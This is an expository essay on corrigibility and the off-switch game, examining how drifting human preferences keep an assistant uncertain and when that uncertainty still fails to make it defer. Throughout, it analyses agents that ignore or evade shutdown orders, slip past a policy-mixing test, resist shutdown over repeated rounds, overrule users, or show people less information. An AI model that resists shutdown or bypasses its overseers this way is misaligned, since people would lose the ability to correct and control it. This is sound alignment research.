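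Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an agent that both assists people and accepts shutdown must handle incomplete and non-Archimedean preferences as well as uncertainty. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. With non-Archimedean preferences, some considerations matter so much that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh them.

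### Confidence in a wrong answer

Losing deference is dangerous when an agent is both wrong and sure, and ordinary design errors can produce such an agent. An agent that is wrong but unsure still has a reason to listen, while one that is right and sure may refuse a correction, but that correction would have been a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single sign error can make an agent ignore human recommendations. In its example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows these odds and updates its belief correctly, and the human can only recommend actions. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. But there is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error. If they have, the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes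 the risky action whatever the human recommends.

The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together 5 percent of the time, and these cases lower the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the humans can expect to lose overall, however well they play. Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, before the damage is done. The average result is still negative. Even if the faulty agent is completely unsure about θ, it is certain that the risky action is good, so it expects to gain more by ignoring the order.

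The humans do better if the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order. The human first recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown. A working agent takes the safe action and scores 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action, then has to stop, and scores 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a way to avoid the point where the order would take effect, it does so, and the humans lose on average again.

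The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent has the right reward function and a correct belief about θ. Carey argues that a designer who could guarantee this would hardly need an off switch, which is meant to work when everything else has failed. He adds that a mistaken prior can be as harmful as a sign error.

In the household example, suppose the assistant's designers allowed for only two ideal temperatures, 20 and 22 degrees, but Ines prefers 17. As before, the assistant expects her to turn the dial up on 80 percent of evenings if her ideal is 22 and on 20 percent if it is 20, and to turn it down on the rest. With the flat at 20 degrees, she turns the dial down ten evenings in a row. Each time, the odds in favor of 20 over 22 rise fourfold, and by the tenth evening they are about a million to one. Her attempts to correct the assistant have made it more confident in the wrong answer.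 It can never conclude that she prefers 17, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

Errors that all the readings share are just as harmful. Suppose the assistant mistakes Ines's politeness for approval, so every reading of an action's value is 2 units too high. If the action is worth −1, the readings will average about 1. The formula r/n has no term for this error, so the assistant's uncertainty still shrinks as readings accumulate. After 100 readings with r = 4, it puts the chance that the action is harmful at about 1 in 3.5 million.

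Designers might try to catch such mistakes by testing the agent's model before trusting it. Carey examines a safeguard called policy mixing, in which the agent starts by following the human's instructions and checks whether its model predicts them. It begins to act on its own judgment if the predictions are accurate, and otherwise defers from then on. He imagines an agent whose model treats a better action and a worse one as the same. The human always chooses the better one, and the agent's predictions seem perfect to it because it can't tell the two apart. It passes the test and then always performs the worse action, so if the better action is shutting down, it will never shut down again.

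### Whether strong evidence can reopen the question

A confident agent might still change its mind if people objected strongly enough. RogerDearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment online, argues in a forum exchange that Bayesian updating never makes an agent uncorrectable. However much evidence supports a belief, an equal amount against it can overturn it. If an agent thinks it understands people, but they are visibly frightened and want to shut it down, it has seen something almost impossible under its model. A good reasoner should then suspect that its model is missing something, perhaps that human values have just changed. RogerDearnaley suggests that about 30 bits of contrary evidence, equivalent to a one in a billion coincidence, should be enough to make the agent look for a new explanation.

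Part of the argument relies on the fact that the average of a Bayesian agent's possible future beliefs equals its present belief. But it doesn't follow, as RogerDearnaley infers, that the next update is as likely to lower the agent's confidence as to raise it. Suppose the assistant is 99 percent sure that Ines wants an action, and she gives the wrong answer 12 percent of the time. She has an 87 percent chance of agreeing, which would raise its confidence to 99.9 percent, and a 13 percent chance of refusing, which would lower it to 93 percent. The average is still 99 percent, but a confident agent should mostly expect to become more confident.

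Reversing a firm belief can also take a while. Suppose, for simplicity, that the action is worth either 1 or −1, and that the assistant puts the chance of harm at 1 in 3.5 million, as before. If Ines misjudges such actions 12 percent of the time, she would have to refuse eight times, independently, before the assistant thought she was probably right. An assistant free to act on its own judgment would overrule her the first seven times. It would learn from each refusal, but an agent that resists seven shutdowns before accepting the eighth is not corrigible as Soares and colleagues defined the term.

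The other side in the exchange similarly argues that corrigibility is supposed to survive the designers' mistakes, and that an agent that accepts correction only until it has updated enough does not have that property. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has, so an agent whose model treats θ as fixed cannot conclude that Ines has changed. It would need some further ability to notice that its model was failing and to build a better one.

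RogerDearnaley accepts that an agent will eventually stop deferring to people who make unreasonable demands, such as being allowed to change their minds indefinitely. But a person whose preferences drift will keep changing her mind. If the assistant assumes her preferences are fixed, it will attribute her repeated changes of mind to confusion, judge her less reliable and consult her less.

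## How drift keeps uncertainty from vanishing

In an early online discussion of CIRL, a commenter worried that if the human and the robot played the game repeatedly, the robot might become so confident that pressing the off switch wouldn't benefit the human that it would stop complying. The commenter suggested that the robot could model the human's utility as changing over time, but feared that this would make learning impossibly hard unless the robot had some information about how the utility was changing.

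### Four premises

Spelled out in full, the suggestion needs four premises:

1. Drift sustains uncertainty. While the preference parameter θ keeps changing, the agent never becomes sure of it.
2. The uncertainty bears on the decision. The agent is unsure whether the human wants this particular action.
3. The human can resolve the uncertainty. Her answer is good evidence of what she wants now.
4. The agent can't cheaply remove the source of the uncertainty by slowing or stopping the changes in her preferences.

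If all four premises hold, the agent always has something to gain by letting the human decide. If premise 3 is false, the agent gains nothing by asking her, and if premise 4 is false, it has another way to become certain. Premises 1 and 2 concern only the agent's belief and its current decision, so they can be tested with simple models.

### Where the uncertainty settles

Suppose that U, the value to Ines of leaving the heating on low overnight, follows a random walk with weekly step variance q. Every week the assistant gets one reading of it from her behavior, with error variance r. Let P be the variance of the assistant's belief just after a reading. Over the next week, drift raises the variance to P + q. The next reading then lowers it to a new value, given by

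1/P_new = 1/(P + q) + 1/r

At the steady state P_new equals P, so the equation becomes P² + qP − qr = 0. Its positive solution is the steady-state variance:

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

*Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* (Sabatini, 2026) derives this formula for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. If q is zero, the filter averages its readings, and its variance shrinks towards zero as r/n. If q is even slightly above zero, the variance does not shrink to zero. The same holds when an agent tracks many quantities at once. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), the filter's uncertainty converges to a unique steady state under conditions that include the observations being informative enough about the hidden state.

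The table shows the steady-state variance when r is 1. The last column shows how many readings of a fixed preference would leave the agent equally uncertain.

| Step variance q | Steady-state variance P | Equivalent readings of a fixed preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.6 |

With q at 0.01, the assistant gets close to its steady state in about 20 weeks, and ten more years of readings make it no more certain. It gives a seven-week-old reading half the weight of a new one, and a year-old reading about 0.5%.

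Premise 1 therefore holds for a random walk, but how much uncertainty remains depends on the assistant's observations as well as on drift. When q is small, P is close to √(qr), so more accurate or more frequent readings reduce it. If the assistant took a reading every day instead of every week, with the same error each time, P would fall from 0.095 to 0.037.

*ECE531 Homework Assignment Number 10 Solution* (2011), from a course at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, shows that as the reading error goes to zero, the variance after a reading also goes to zero, and the variance just before the next reading goes to q. An assistant that could read Ines perfectly would be unsure only about what had changed since its last reading. More capable assistants will probably read people better, so drift may leave them less uncertain than today's systems.

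### Close calls and clear ones

Premise 2 requires that the remaining uncertainty could change what the agent does. The next table combines the steady-state variance above with the standard formula for Δ when the agent's belief is normally distributed and the human is rational. Both results are standard, but the combined calculation is illustrative and is not a published theorem about assistants. As before, r is 1, and m is the assistant's best estimate of the action's value.

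| Step variance q | Δ when m = 0 | Δ when m = 0.3 | Δ when m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.123 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.314 | 0.186 | 0.038 |

When q is 0.01, drift preserves a reason to ask about close calls but almost no reason to ask about clear ones. Drift matters for the close calls because, if the preference were fixed, ten years of weekly readings would reduce Δ to 0.018 at a mean of 0 and to almost zero at a mean of 0.3.

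If questions take even a little of Ines's time and attention, the assistant should ask over a narrower range of estimates. When each question takes 0.01 units, the assistant should ask only if its estimate of an action's value is within about 0.45 of zero. At 0.05 units the range shrinks to 0.19, and above 0.123 units the assistant should never ask. If it estimates an action's value at 1, it shouldn't ask even when a question takes only 0.0001 units.

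These figures cover only the current decision. An answer also helps with later decisions, so asking is worth somewhat more than Δ. But drift limits this extra benefit, because the answer goes out of date like any other reading.

Drift also makes the assistant more tolerant of human error. Under the noisy-choice rule, the assistant waits as long as β, the human's unreliability, is below P/(2|m|). With a fixed preference, this threshold eventually falls to zero. With drift at q = 0.01, it never falls below about 0.16 for an action with an estimated value of 0.3, or about 0.05 for one with an estimated value of 1.

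In the heating example, suppose Ines's ideal temperature θ drifts by about 0.3 degrees a week, and the assistant's weekly readings of it are off by about 1 degree. The assistant's uncertainty about θ then settles at about half a degree. With the squared-distance reward, raising the flat from 20 to 22 degrees is worth 4(θ − 21) units to her. Asking her first is worth 0.81 units if the assistant's best estimate of θ is 21 degrees, but only 0.02 if it is 22.

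Heating the flat from 12 degrees to 20 is still clearly the right choice. Ines would refuse only if her ideal temperature were below 16, almost ten standard deviations below an estimate of 21.

Permanent shutdown may be a clear decision of this kind. An assistant can be unsure which temperature or dinner Ines would like this week and still be confident that she is better off with an assistant than without one. Drift in her everyday tastes would then give it a reason to check its plans with her, but hardly any reason to let her remove it. Drift can make the assistant more willing to accept shutdown only if it makes the assistant doubt the value of its service as a whole.

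A clear decision can also become a close one as preferences change. With q at 0.01, an estimate that starts at 1 has about a 30 percent chance of coming within 0.3 of zero at some point in the next year. But a random walk also moves preferences further from where they began as time passes. The chance that the estimate is within 0.3 of zero is about 10 percent after ten years and 3 percent after a hundred. An agent tracking such preferences will therefore keep facing close decisions indefinitely, but less and less often.

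### Preferences that return to an average

Few people's tastes wander without limit, so the second drift rule pulls them back towards a long-run average. With ρ at 0.9, q at 0.01 and r at 1, the steady-state variance is 0.043, less than half that of the random walk. Without any readings, the variance still could not rise above 0.053.

The pull matters much less when the steps are large, because each reading then limits the uncertainty far more than the pull does. In WPI's worked example, with ρ at 0.9 and both q and r at 1, the variance settles at 0.597, compared with 0.618 for a random walk.

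The pull also keeps the preference from drifting far, which weakens premise 2 more than the lower variance does. If an action's long-run average value is 1 and q is 0.01, its value in any week has a standard deviation of 0.23. The value is negative in about one week in 150,000, so a clear decision about the action stays clear indefinitely.

The assistant may not know the long-run average at first, but the average is fixed, so the assistant can learn it from experience just as it would learn a fixed θ. After many years, the assistant is uncertain only about how far this week's preference is from the average. If Ines's ideal temperature always stays between 19 and 23 degrees, that uncertainty will never make the assistant doubt whether to heat a flat at 12 degrees.

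### Preferences that switch

Under the third rule, preferences stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the ideal way to update a belief about something that can change this way. While the belief is weak, old evidence gradually loses its influence. Once the belief is strong, further evidence in its favor hardly strengthens it.

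Suppose Ines's ideal is either 20 or 22 degrees and has a 2 percent chance of switching each week. The assistant sees her adjust the dial once a week, and 80 percent of her adjustments point to her true ideal. If they all point to 22, the assistant's confidence in 22 levels off at 99.3 percent after each adjustment and falls to 97.4 percent before the next, because she may have switched in the meantime. If her preference were fixed, its confidence would climb towards 100 percent.

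Raising the flat from 20 to 22 gains or loses 4 units, depending on which temperature Ines prefers, so asking first is worth about 0.03 units just after an adjustment and 0.11 just before the next one. If Ines then switches to 20, the assistant still assigns a 90 percent probability to 22 after one contrary adjustment and 66 percent after two. Only after a third in a row does it consider 20 more likely. In the weeks before that, it is confident or fairly confident in the wrong answer, which is when it most needs her correction.

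In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) study an agent that has to judge whether an apparent change of mind really comes from the user. They prove that asking is better than guessing if the cost of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the agent's chance of error without asking, where a mistake has a cost of 1. An agent that is 99.3 percent sure should therefore ask only if the cost and the chance of a wrong answer add up to less than 0.7 percent. Hossain and colleagues' agent asks when its probabilities for the possible responses are close to even, and they set the threshold to allow at most one question per twelve interactions.

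Some evidence suggests that everyday preferences change in jumps. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks as part of *HorizonBench*, a test of AI assistants. Participants named experiences they had planned, such as a trip, and rated six preferences that each experience might affect, once beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events left preferences roughly unchanged. But the three-point threshold would miss slow drift, so the study doesn't rule it out.

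Different preferences also change at different speeds. Hossain and colleagues sort their agent's beliefs about a user into stable, contextual and transient preferences, and let its confidence fade at a different rate for each. Without new evidence, the agent loses half its confidence in about 69 days for stable preferences, 7 days for contextual ones and 1.4 days for transient ones. These figures exclude a further adjustment that the system learns. When Hossain and colleagues let the system learn the three rates as well, the rates converged towards a single value, and the agent accepted fewer genuine changes in preference.

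If real preferences follow this pattern, drift sustains the most uncertainty about passing wishes and the least about lasting values. An agent would often have reason to ask whether Ines wants a short answer today, but much less reason to ask whether she still cares about honesty, even though a confident mistake about that could do more harm.

### An agent that thinks preferences are fixed

Drift in the person's preferences creates uncertainty only if the agent's model allows for drift. Preference-learning methods have often left it out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* reported that a central assumption of the main approaches in 2019 was that people choose almost optimally according to stationary preferences.

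Sabatini simulated two filters tracking the same random walk for 50 steps. One had the correct value of q, and the other had q set to zero. The second, which he calls "sleepy", gave less and less weight to new readings and fell behind the random walk, while the first kept following it.

To show the size of the resulting error, the next table compares two assistants that each take one reading a week of a preference that follows a random walk, with q = 0.01 and r = 1. The first assumes the preference is fixed, so it averages all its readings. The second uses the correct model.

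| Weeks | Uncertainty of the fixed-preference assistant | Its actual typical error | Uncertainty and typical error with the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 52 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 520 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 0.31 |

After ten weeks the two assistants are about equally accurate. After ten years the first assistant's estimates are typically off by 1.3, about thirty times more than it thinks. If it estimates an action's value at 0.3, it puts the chance that the action is harmful at less than one in a billion, so it has no reason to ask the person, even though their preferences keep changing.

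When a preference switches suddenly, the fixed-preference assistant takes as long to unlearn the old preference as it took to learn it. After a year in which 80 percent of Ines's adjustments pointed to 22 degrees, it would need about another year of adjustments pointing mostly to 20 before its estimate switched to 20. The assistant that expected switches needed three contrary adjustments in a row.

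People handle this kind of problem fairly well. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* tested people on a task in which the right answer could change without warning. 76.7 percent of the participants did better than a decision-maker who weighted all the evidence equally without error, which is the correct method only if the answer never changes.

An assistant also needs a reasonable estimate of how fast preferences drift. Suppose the true drift rate, q, is 0.01, so that the lowest possible error variance is 0.095. An assistant that assumes a q of 1 overreacts to every reading, and its error variance is 0.45. One that assumes a q of 0.0001 reacts too slowly, and its error variance is 0.50. They are about equally inaccurate, but the first estimates its variance at 0.62 and the second at 0.01. The first therefore asks more often than it needs to, while the second has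 almost stopped asking. Sabatini also advises that a mild overestimate of q is often less dangerous than an underestimate, because a filter that reacts too slowly may eventually stop reacting at all.

An agent can look for such errors in its own forecasts. WPI proves that when a Kalman filter has the right model, its forecast errors are uncorrelated with one another. If, week after week, Ines wants more warmth than the assistant predicted, the assistant's model is probably missing some drift. If its designers have built it to check for such patterns and revise its model, the agent has some of the information that the forum commenter thought it would lack.

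### What happens to personalized agents after a change

Experiments with language-model agents show similar failures. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an agent to learn about a user. The agent can ask a question before acting when it notices an ambiguity, or it can accept a correction after acting wrongly. The paper's system, PAHF, uses both.

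They prove that asking questions beforehand is not enough if the agent sees nothing ambiguous. Suppose a user's preference switches once, at a random point in 1,000 rounds, and the instructions look the same before and after. An agent that ignores feedback on its actions behaves the same way whenever the switch happens, so it makes at least 250 mistakes on average. If it accepts corrections, and the first one tells it the right action, it makes only one mistake. More generally, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds without this feedback, but is at most the number of switches with it.

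The proof assumes that the agent never finds a round ambiguous enough to ask about. This fits an agent whose model leaves out the switch. An agent that knew the switch could come at any time would be about 50 percent sure by the middle of the run, and would have an obvious reason to ask. The theorem is therefore best read as showing that agents that don't expect change need the user to correct them, because their own doubts won't prompt them to ask.

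Liang and colleagues tested four agents based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The agents fetched and placed objects for 40 simulated users in one set of tasks and shopped for 20 simulated users in the other. They learned each user's preferences and were then tested without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and retested them. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed correctly.

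| Agent | Objects, before the change | Objects, after the change | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the object tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after users' preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Once it had stored a confident note about a user, it no longer noticed ambiguity and rarely asked, even though it kept making mistakes. In the shopping tasks, the same agent did improve after the second learning period, but it still did worse than the agents that accepted corrections.

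These were harsh tests of drift. In the object tasks, the researchers reversed the reasoning behind each user's preferences, so someone who used to want herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. Real tastes seldom reverse all at once. But the simulated users gave reliable corrections, which made recovery easier than it might be with real people.

Newer models have trouble with a subtler kind of change. In *HorizonBench*, simulated users mention a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying how it has changed what they want from the assistant. The model must then choose the response that suits the user now, and one of the wrong options suits the user's earlier preference. Li and colleagues found that when the 25 models in their main comparison made mistakes, all of them chose this outdated option disproportionately often. It accounted for an average of 29.2 percent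 of their errors, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. The models were also an average of 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

Those differences are small, and the models did poorly on unchanged preferences too, so outdated beliefs explain only part of their errors. A follow-up test by Li and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations that mattered for each of 200 questions. The two models answered 27 and 58 percent correctly, no better than with the full six-month history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had evidence of an event in the user's life but often failed to infer how it affected the user's preferences.

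*STALE* (2026) tests the related ability to recognize that a new observation has made an old memory invalid, and then revise other beliefs that depended on it. If Ines mentions that she has started working nights, the assistant should doubt its whole schedule for heating and dinner, even though she hasn't mentioned either. That doubt would give it a reason to ask. Models in *HorizonBench* can only choose from a set of responses, so its results don't show how often they would have asked if they could.

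### Whether drift makes learning too hard

The commenter feared that changing preferences would make learning impossibly hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues partly answer this by proving a guarantee for exogenous drift, with algorithms that run in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. The bound on the average shortfall from the guaranteed reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, apart from smaller factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. It takes about four times as many if the human and assistant agree in advance on a code for signaling a change of strategy.

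In every round of this model, the human knows her current preference and acts on it. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, so it can learn which response to each of her actions works best without predicting how her preferences will change. Ines's assistant would see her turn the dial, but it couldn't directly observe how satisfied she was with the result. It would have to infer that from her behavior, and the inference would again depend on a model of how her preferences change.

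## When lasting uncertainty does not produce deference

Drift can keep an assistant unsure of what Ines wants for as long as it works for her. But that uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if premise 3 holds, so that her answer is good evidence of whether an action would serve her. In the original off-switch game, the human's answer is perfect evidence because the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Ines knows her own tastes, but she may know much less than the assistant about the action it plans to take.

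### When each side knows something different

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the human and the assistant incomplete information, with each making a private observation of the situation. The game is otherwise the same as the original. The players share a payoff, the human is rational, and asking doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff, assuming that each player knows the other's strategy.

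In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that suits either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
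|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can judge the code only by which version she has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she stops it, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant never waits, its best average payoff is 0.5. The best pair of strategies averages 1.75, with the assistant running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern.

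When the assistant has legacy code, waiting for the human's decision would do harm. The human is rational, but she can't see the code, so she would stop it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. The assistant therefore acts without waiting for her, and on average she is better off.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks, it is optimal for the assistant always to wait, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. If instead the human has no useful information that the assistant lacks, it is optimal for the assistant never to wait.

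If the assistant can tell Ines which code it has, she can make every decision correctly, and the average payoff rises to 2. The average is also 2 if she tells the assistant her version and lets it decide. Under the theory, an assistant that reports to Ines is therefore as good as one that questions her and then decides alone.

Drift keeps giving Ines private information, because only she knows how her tastes have just changed. But that doesn't always make it best for the assistant to wait for her answer. For example, suppose heating the flat overnight is worth x + y, where x is how much she wants the warmth and y is the effect of tonight's electricity price. She knows only x, and the assistant knows only y. The assistant's belief about x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If she ignores the price when she answers, the assistant does best by waiting only when y is within about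 0.8s of zero.

With the weekly drift and reading error used earlier (q = 0.01, r = 1), s settles at 0.31, so the assistant waits if the price effect is smaller than 0.25. If her preference were fixed, ten years of weekly readings would shrink that limit to 0.035. Drift therefore preserves deference when the assistant's private information matters little. When the price matters a lot, the assistant does better by deciding without her, unless it can tell her the price and she takes it into account.

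### Why telling the human more can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues use a variant of the same example to show that giving the human more information does not always make the assistant more willing to wait. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Operating system | Payoff from running type A | Payoff from running type B |
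|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant then does best to wait with both types of code. The human allows the code on 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average payoff of 1.

If she instead sees the full number and the assistant still always waits, she also allows the code on 1.1, and the average rises to 1.17. The assistant can do better by running type A at once and waiting only with type B. She then knows that any code she has to judge is type B, so she stops it on 1.0 and allows it otherwise, which raises the average to 1.33. The code now runs in every case except the one that loses 5, a result they could not achieve when she saw only the first digit. The assistant consults her half as often, even though she has become a better judge.

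Part of the explanation is that waiting conveys information. When the assistant acts at once on type A code, she can infer from its waiting that the code is type B. Giving either player better information changes which message is most useful, and the best arrangement may then involve more waiting or less. Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant may wait less when it has less information. In another of their examples, adding one message to the assistant's vocabulary changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

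Real people may not infer anything from an assistant's decision to wait, so Garber and colleagues also study a human who judges only by her own observation. Giving this human more information can still make the assistant defer to her less. It can also lower the payoff they share, which never happens when both play optimally. An assistant that could choose what to show such a person might therefore have a reason to show her less.

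In these examples the assistant bypasses the human because doing so raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues explain that someone could still object, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples, but the general result doesn't depend on this. A rational human's veto is sure to be worth waiting for only if the assistant has no useful information that she lacks.

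*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each choose between two actions or let a human choose for them. The agents are unsure whether they are in a game where each has a best action regardless of what the other does, or in one like rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which game it is in, an agent becomes more likely to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. An agent that accepts supervision therefore does not always expect the supervisor to judge well.

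### Answers the agent doesn't want or doesn't trust

One of Neth's two objections to the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference is that an agent may not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected value and are certain to update correctly, and Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet either condition.

Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes, and designers might choose one for the sake of caution. Suppose a hotel booking has a 20 percent chance of being worth 20 to Alice and an 80 percent chance of being worth −10, and she answers questions about it correctly 90 percent of the time. An agent that maximizes expected value would ask her, because asking is worth 2.8, while booking without asking is worth −4 and not booking is worth 0. Another agent might start from the worst outcome and weight each step up from it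 by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. This agent would value asking at −0.9, because her answer could lead it to make a bad booking, so it would leave the hotel unbooked without asking her.

An agent may also doubt its own ability to learn. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents must approximate it, and an advanced agent would probably know that its updating could go wrong. When the assistant is deciding on Alice's hotel, a chance that it will act on the opposite of her answer counts against asking her as much as an equal chance that her answer is wrong.

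Neth's objection is weaker when the human's veto takes effect automatically, because the agent doesn't have to interpret her answer. If she is also perfectly rational, waiting is at least as good as acting in every possible case, so even a very cautious agent can accept waiting. The objection matters more for an agent that has to interpret an answer and then choose, or one that deals with a person who makes mistakes.

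Neth also objects that the agent may not expect to learn the person's actual preferences. It might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Designers could try to build an agent that ignores these possibilities, but it would then model human psychology poorly and do badly at many tasks that involve people.

However rare misleading answers are, a sufficiently confident agent will prefer not to defer. Suppose the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −1 and 99 to Alice, with every value equally likely, so it is 99 percent sure she wants it. It will book without asking if she gives the wrong answer more than about once in 10,000 times. Whether the agent defers therefore depends heavily on its prior, the belief it starts with. Neth considers this a serious problem, because the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human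 preferences correctly, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single irreversible action could be catastrophic, and gives Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that was confident in the plan and unsure whether people's answers reflected their real preferences might go ahead without asking.

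Drift partly answers this objection because it limits how confident the assistant can become. But it also makes answers that people give in advance less reliable. Suppose Alice either likes or dislikes a certain kind of hotel, so that a stay is worth 1 or −1 to her, and she has a 2 percent chance each week of switching. If she answers perfectly 20 weeks before the trip, there is still a 28 percent chance that her answer will be wrong by the time she arrives. The assistant's own estimate becomes less reliable in the same way, so asking her is still better than not asking, but the incentive to ask is only 44 percent of what it would be if she were leaving today.

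### Asking and obeying

An agent can learn from a person without letting her decide. Neth points out that the value of information gives the agent a reason to learn from her but not to obey. An agent that maximizes expected value always has reason to listen if it can then choose freely, because it would never do worse by hearing her answer first than by acting at once.

Suppose Alice answers wrongly 2 percent of the time, and the assistant is 90 percent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40. Obeying her answer is worth 39.7, so the assistant prefers not to obey. Hearing her answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because the assistant would book whatever she said. After one refusal, it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8. It would need a second, independent refusal to change its mind.

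An assistant can learn what Ines wants in many ways that don't involve deferring to her, such as watching her, reading her messages or testing her reactions. Because her preferences drift, it has a lasting reason to do these things, but that doesn't guarantee it will stop when she tells it to.

Watching a person also has limits, even when the person is perfectly rational. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the human's most informative move could still leave the robot favoring the wrong shape. The robot could have resolved this by asking a question, or by proposing its next move and dropping it when the human objected.

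A definition by Carey and Everitt separates these abilities. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) sets it out, an agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It always shuts down when someone asks it to.
- It makes sure that people issue the order whenever leaving it on would do more harm than good on average.
- Shutting it down is never harmful.

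An assistant that stops on command but doesn't tell Ines about a harmful plan meets only the first condition, while one that reports everything and then overrules her meets only the second. Uncertainty about her preferences gives an agent a reason to exchange information with her, but the first condition requires it to obey even orders it thinks are mistaken. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds this requirement into its model by counting the off switch as working only if, after the agent has waited, the human's order to switch off leaves it off.

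### A hundred rounds

The off-switch games so far have only one round. Garber and colleagues suggest studying repeated play and cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who showed how repetition changes the agent's incentives.

In Freedman and Gleave's example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It doesn't know these values. In each round it can act, propose an action, do nothing or shut down, and shutting down ends the game. The human can approve a proposal or tell the agent to shut down, but the agent decides whether to comply.

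Suppose the agent proposes the bad action in the first round and the human tells it to shut down. With only one round, the agent would have no reason to refuse. But with 99 rounds left, it can idle for the rest of this round and propose the other action in the next. If she approves, it can earn 99 units. Since idling and asking don't reduce its reward, even a 1 percent chance that the other action is good gives the agent a reason to stay on. It learns from her order and doesn't carry out the action she rejected, but it doesn't shut down.

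Freedman and Gleave trace this to the human having too few possible replies. She cannot reject one action without ending the game, so an order to shut down may mean only that she dislikes the current proposal. They add a third reply, "wait", which cancels the proposal and leaves the agent on. A rational human will use it whenever the agent has a better action to offer. If she orders a shutdown instead, the agent can conclude that none of its actions is worth taking and that it has nothing to gain by staying on.

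The repair depends on the human using the replies correctly. Freedman and Gleave consider a human who wrongly orders a shutdown for 10 percent of good plans. Suppose the agent proposes an action worth 1 unit in each of 100 rounds. If each mistake cancels only that round's action, the agent still achieves 90 units on average. If a mistake ends the game, it averages only about 9, because the first mistake usually comes early. An agent that would readily accept a person's pauses could therefore have a strong reason to resist the same person's orders that end the game. Freedman and Gleave add that people are likely to make more mistakes when they have to judge long, complicated plans.

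Asking also takes up the human's time. Most people would tire of a household robot that asked permission to pick up every mug. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their idling agent is not strictly corrigible, but it behaves cautiously, and that may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. This is less reassuring if the agent can do harm while it idles, for example by working around its off switch.

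### Pauses and final shutdowns when preferences drift

The "wait" repair works if the human's preferences stay the same. If every action is bad today and always will be, the agent loses nothing by shutting down for good. If preferences drift, it may lose something, because an action that is bad today may become good later.

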